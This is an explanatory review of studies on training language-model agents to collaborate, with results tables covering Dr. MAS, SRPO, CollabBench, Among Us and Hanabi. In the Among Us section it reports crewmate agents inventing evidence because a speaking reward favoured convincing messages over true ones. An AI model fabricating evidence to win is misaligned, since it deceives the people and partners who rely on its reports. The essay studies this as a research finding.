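### Separate averages for separate agents

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) kept a single reward for the final result but changed what training compares it with. Suppose a team attempts a question four times and succeeds twice. Its search agent acts once in each successful run and three times in each failed one, because the team keeps searching when it finds nothing. GRPO gives two of the search agent's outputs an advantage of +1 and the other six −1. On balance, training discourages the search agent's actions, even if its searches were sensible.

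Dr. MAS compares each reward with the average over that agent's own outputs, which is 0.25 in this example. The search agent's advantages then sum to zero, and training favours its outputs from the successful runs over those from the others. The change also prevented most of the sudden large updates that made ordinary GRPO unstable.

Feng and colleagues tested two kinds of team. For mathematics, a solver proposed answers and a verifier accepted them or asked for another attempt. For questions that required searching, a verifier decided whether the team needed more evidence, a second agent searched and a third wrote the answer. These are average accuracies when each agent trained its own copy of the model:

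| Task and model | Single agent, GRPO | Team, GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

The low 28.0% result comes from the Qwen2.5-7B team, which learned to stop calling its search agent when trained with ordinary GRPO. Feng and colleagues report overall gains over GRPO of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, but these are relative increases, and most of the search gain comes from this one failed team. The Dr. MAS teams in the table beat a single trained agent by 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

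Rewarding only the answer can therefore produce a useful team, at least when training keeps each agent's updates under control. But the agents in these teams split the work but had the same facts, so the results don't show whether they learned to tell a partner something it couldn't see. The agents also worked with the partners they had trained with.

### Strategic risk aversion

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) argue that free-riding helps explain why trained agents often fail with new partners. An agent that has learned to leave the work to its partner is likely to fail if the new partner has learned to do the same.

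The problem can be modeled as a game in which the players share a reward but each takes a penalty for its own effort. In the simplest example, both players get 1 if at least one of them works, and a player who works loses 0.4. If one player always works, the other does best by resting, since it then gets 1 instead of 0.6. This arrangement is stable, but two resting players from different pairs would get nothing if they were paired with each other.

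The proposed remedy is strategic risk aversion. Each agent judges its strategy x by how it would do if its partner behaved somewhat worse than expected:

```
value of x = min over p of [ U(x, p) + (1/τ)·KL(p, q) ]
```

Here q is the partner's real strategy, p is an imagined worse one and U is the agent's expected payoff. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q) adds a penalty that grows as p moves away from q, so the agent doesn't have to prepare for very implausible partners. A larger τ reduces this penalty, which makes the agent more cautious.

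Suppose the partner works 95% of the time. Resting then yields 0.95 on average and working yields 0.6, so an ordinary agent rests. With τ = 10, the worst case for a resting agent is a partner who never works. Resting then yields 0, and the penalty raises this to log(1/0.05)/10, or about 0.30. Working still yields 0.6, because the agent gets the reward by itself, so the cautious agent works.

Qu and colleagues prove that enough risk aversion limits free-riding in symmetric two-player games of this kind. Once risk aversion τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game, the amounts the two players spend on effort differ by at most δ in any equilibrium. Halving δ therefore quadruples the risk aversion needed for this guarantee.

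Their training algorithm, Strategically Risk-averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), gives each agent an adversary that plays the partner's part:

1. The agent and its adversary attempt the task together.
2. Training updates the agent to increase its reward.
3. Training updates the adversary to reduce that reward, with a penalty for straying from the real partner's current behaviour.
4. The agents repeat these steps as their strategies change.

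Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard method in which agents learn with their real partners. SRPO took about twice as long to train. The main tests used small neural networks in games, including a kitchen where both agents earned points for delivering onions but each was penalised for its own movements. In all 30 runs with IPPO, one agent learned to avoid moving and let the other do the work. With SRPO, both agents contributed, and they did about as well with partners from other runs as with their own.

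In the test with language models, Qu and colleagues trained four Qwen models on debates about school mathematics problems, then paired models that hadn't trained together. In each debate, two agents answered independently, then revised their answers twice after seeing what both had written. A problem counted as solved only if both agents ended with the right answer.

| Pair | IPPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
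| Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-4B | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-3B | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 73.2% |

SRPO also helped when the partner was a Llama 3.2-1B model with no debate training. The Qwen agents' own accuracy was about 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points higher when they were trained with SRPO than with IPPO. When a debate began with one right and one wrong answer, SRPO agents more often ended with both right. They were apparently harder to mislead, better at persuading a mistaken partner, or both.

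These results are preliminary, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, because they trained each model only once with each method. The largest gain, 13.8 points, may be largely due to one unlucky IPPO run. With IPPO, Qwen3-4B did much worse alongside Qwen3-0.6B than alongside the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, but this difference nearly disappeared with SRPO.

The debate also tests only some of the skills a pair of agents needs in a maze. Both agents saw the whole question, and Qu and colleagues describe no separate reward for messages. An agent could learn when to trust its partner's argument, but it did not need to work out which facts its partner was missing.

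### Rewards for sending messages

Two earlier projects, CollabLLM and SWEET-RL, used simulated users to train models to collaborate with people. CollabLLM rewards a reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation, and SWEET-RL has a second model score individual turns, so neither rewards only the final answer. Because the simulated user knows things the model has to find out, such as what a document should contain, this training could teach a model to ask better questions. It gives less practice in informing a partner who lacks half the facts.

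*CollabBench* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a partner in two shared environments, a cooking game and a household game where two players find objects and put them in the right place. DeepSeek-V3.1 played the partner with different personalities, such as an anxious player who often sends messages. The reward had two main parts, one for completing the task efficiently and one for behaviour at each step. The second included a bonus for choosing to send a message and a language model's rating of how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agent was.

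The trained model needed an average of 68 steps to finish the household tasks, compared with 87 before training and 65 for GPT-5.2. Its score in the cooking game rose from 86 to 101, still well below GPT-5.2's 136. Ratings of its helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy rose by 24.4% on average, but DeepSeek-V3.1 both played the partner and gave these ratings, so they aren't very independent.

The most relevant test trained the same model on efficiency alone. The model got faster at the tasks but gradually stopped communicating and played as if it had no partner. This shows that rewarding only results can train communication out of a model. It also suggests that the task didn't need much communication, since a player could search the rooms itself. In a study with 15 people, both this version and the one trained with the extra reward finished in fewer steps than the untrained model. The participants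 preferred the version with the extra reward, which communicated, and described the other as efficient but cold.

The comparison removed both the message bonus and the ratings, so we can't tell which one kept the agent talking. The bonus rewarded an agent for sending any message, useful or not, and the ratings were partly meant to prevent useless ones.

Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) took the opposite approach in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, penalising unnecessary messages in the reward for teams that wrote documents. Without the penalty, conversations grew from 8.3 to 10.6 turns and the writing score fell from 98.7% to 96.1%. More messages are evidently not always better, though the agents in these teams shared the instructions and all approved facts.

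### Training agents to listen

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a task in which private information matters more. They trained RWKV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, to play a text version of the game *Among Us*. Four crewmates complete tasks in a grid of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. Players see only what happens in their own room. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote someone out.

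Sarkar and colleagues trained versions of the same model with different rewards:

- One version was rewarded only for winning and completing tasks.
- Another also had listening training. Before and after each message, every crewmate had to name the likely imposter, and training raised the probability of the right name.
- The full version added a speaking reward, equal to the change in the crewmates' total probability for the true imposter after a message. If a message raised one crewmate's probability from 0.25 to 0.50 and another's from 0.25 to 0.40, the speaker would receive 0.40.

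The untrained model won less than 20% of its games. Agents trained to win and complete tasks did considerably better, but they still couldn't reason well about who the imposter was. Even when they started from a model that had learned to listen, they soon lost the skill and voted for the other players at random. The full version, with listening and speaking training, won about twice as often as the version without either.

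Most of that improvement came from listening training. The speaking reward added relatively little, because agents that had learned to listen were already sharing their suspicions. This fits the one-bit example, in which better speaking helps little until the partner uses what it hears. Sarkar and colleagues don't report results for the speaking reward without listening training, so the experiment can't show how much that reward would have helped alone.

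The result only partly supports the separate-skill view. As that view predicts, a reward for winning wasn't enough to teach good communication. But the listening training also rewarded a correct answer, the imposter's name, and gave no reward for informing anyone. Asking for that answer repeatedly during the conversation achieved most of what a reward for messages was meant to achieve.

When all the crewmates were trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the only player who spoke, the imposter. This strategy won nearly every game at first, but it would fail if the imposter knew about it or if a crewmate had not learned it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate fixed while the others learned.

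The speaking reward also favored convincing messages, whether or not they were true. Crewmates sometimes invented evidence to get the right player voted out. In a maze, a false report about a wall could make the agents fail, so a reward for messages would have to depend on their accuracy.

### New partners and new tasks

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that training in one cooperative game helps in another. The researchers used Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 6,000 examples from games played by o3, with a language model's ratings of every possible move, including the hints.

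The training raised the model's average score by 7.5 points out of 25, to about two and a half times its original level. The model still trailed OpenAI's o4-mini by about three points. Training the model instead to imitate games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini improved its score by only about 21%.

The trained model also did better in a game where ten agents each choose a number and the total must match a hidden target. Teams won 73.0% and 71.5% of games in two rounds of testing, compared with 61.0% and 60.5% before training. Its results in a mathematics competition hardly changed, which is what we would expect if cooperation and mathematics are partly separate skills. But the agents in the number game don't exchange messages, so the training may have taught them to anticipate others rather than to inform them. Some of the gain in Hanabi probably came from learning to play the cards better.

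The studies differ a good deal in what they rewarded and how far they tested the result:

| Training task | Did messages earn a reward? | Did agents hold private facts? | What was new in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and search teams | No | No | Questions |
| Mathematics debate | No separate reward | No | Partners |
| Household and cooking games | Yes | Partly | Human partners, in the household game |
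| *Among Us* | In the full version | Yes | Numbers of players and tasks |
| Hanabi | Yes, as rated hints | Yes | A game without messages |

The last column omits the simulated partners in the household game because the personalities used in training were slight variations of those in the test. The mathematics debate is the better test of how agents work with new partners, but its agents had no private facts to share.

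Two papers from November 2026 give different impressions of how well current models cope with unfamiliar partners without being trained to. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) paired leading models with independently developed partners on very simple tasks. The models struggled, mostly because they understood the coordination problem poorly and didn't reason well about their partners' beliefs.

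In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got the best results so far on two cooperative games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. Their agents wrote a program to play each game and improved it by having it play with copies of itself. The researchers attribute the success to the growing general capability of language models, which supports the view that the collaboration gap disappears as models become more capable.

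The papers, which share two authors, don't necessarily conflict. An agent that writes a program can test it in many practice games before it meets a partner, while an agent in a live conversation has to sort out misunderstandings as they arise. The maze experiments are more like the live conversation.

### The same model with and without a reward for messages

No published study appears to have trained language models on the original maze task or the programming tasks of Khatua and colleagues. Shi and colleagues trained small transformers to exchange probabilities about mazes but left the language models unchanged.

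Two of the studies each trained one base model with and without a reward for messages. Sarkar and colleagues isolated the speaking reward and found that it added little once agents had learned to listen. In *CollabBench*, the agent stopped talking without the extra reward but could still finish the task. Neither study compared its teams with a single agent that had all the facts, so we don't know whether the reward narrowed a collaboration gap or just improved play in general.

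*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), from October, describes a training task better suited to the question. A team has to choose the best of several options, each rated −1, 0 or +1 on various attributes, but each agent receives only some of the ratings. The agents discuss the options in ordinary language and then answer privately. The training environment scores both the messages and the answers. The number of agents can vary, and they may or may not know who holds a missing rating.

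The method, called CoSIR, aims to teach agents to share, request and use information in conversations about tasks they haven't trained on. Researchers could also use its separate scores to directly test the view that collaboration is a separate skill. They could train one copy of a model on both scores and another on the private answers alone, then compare how well each copy does in a pair with how well it does alone with the whole table.
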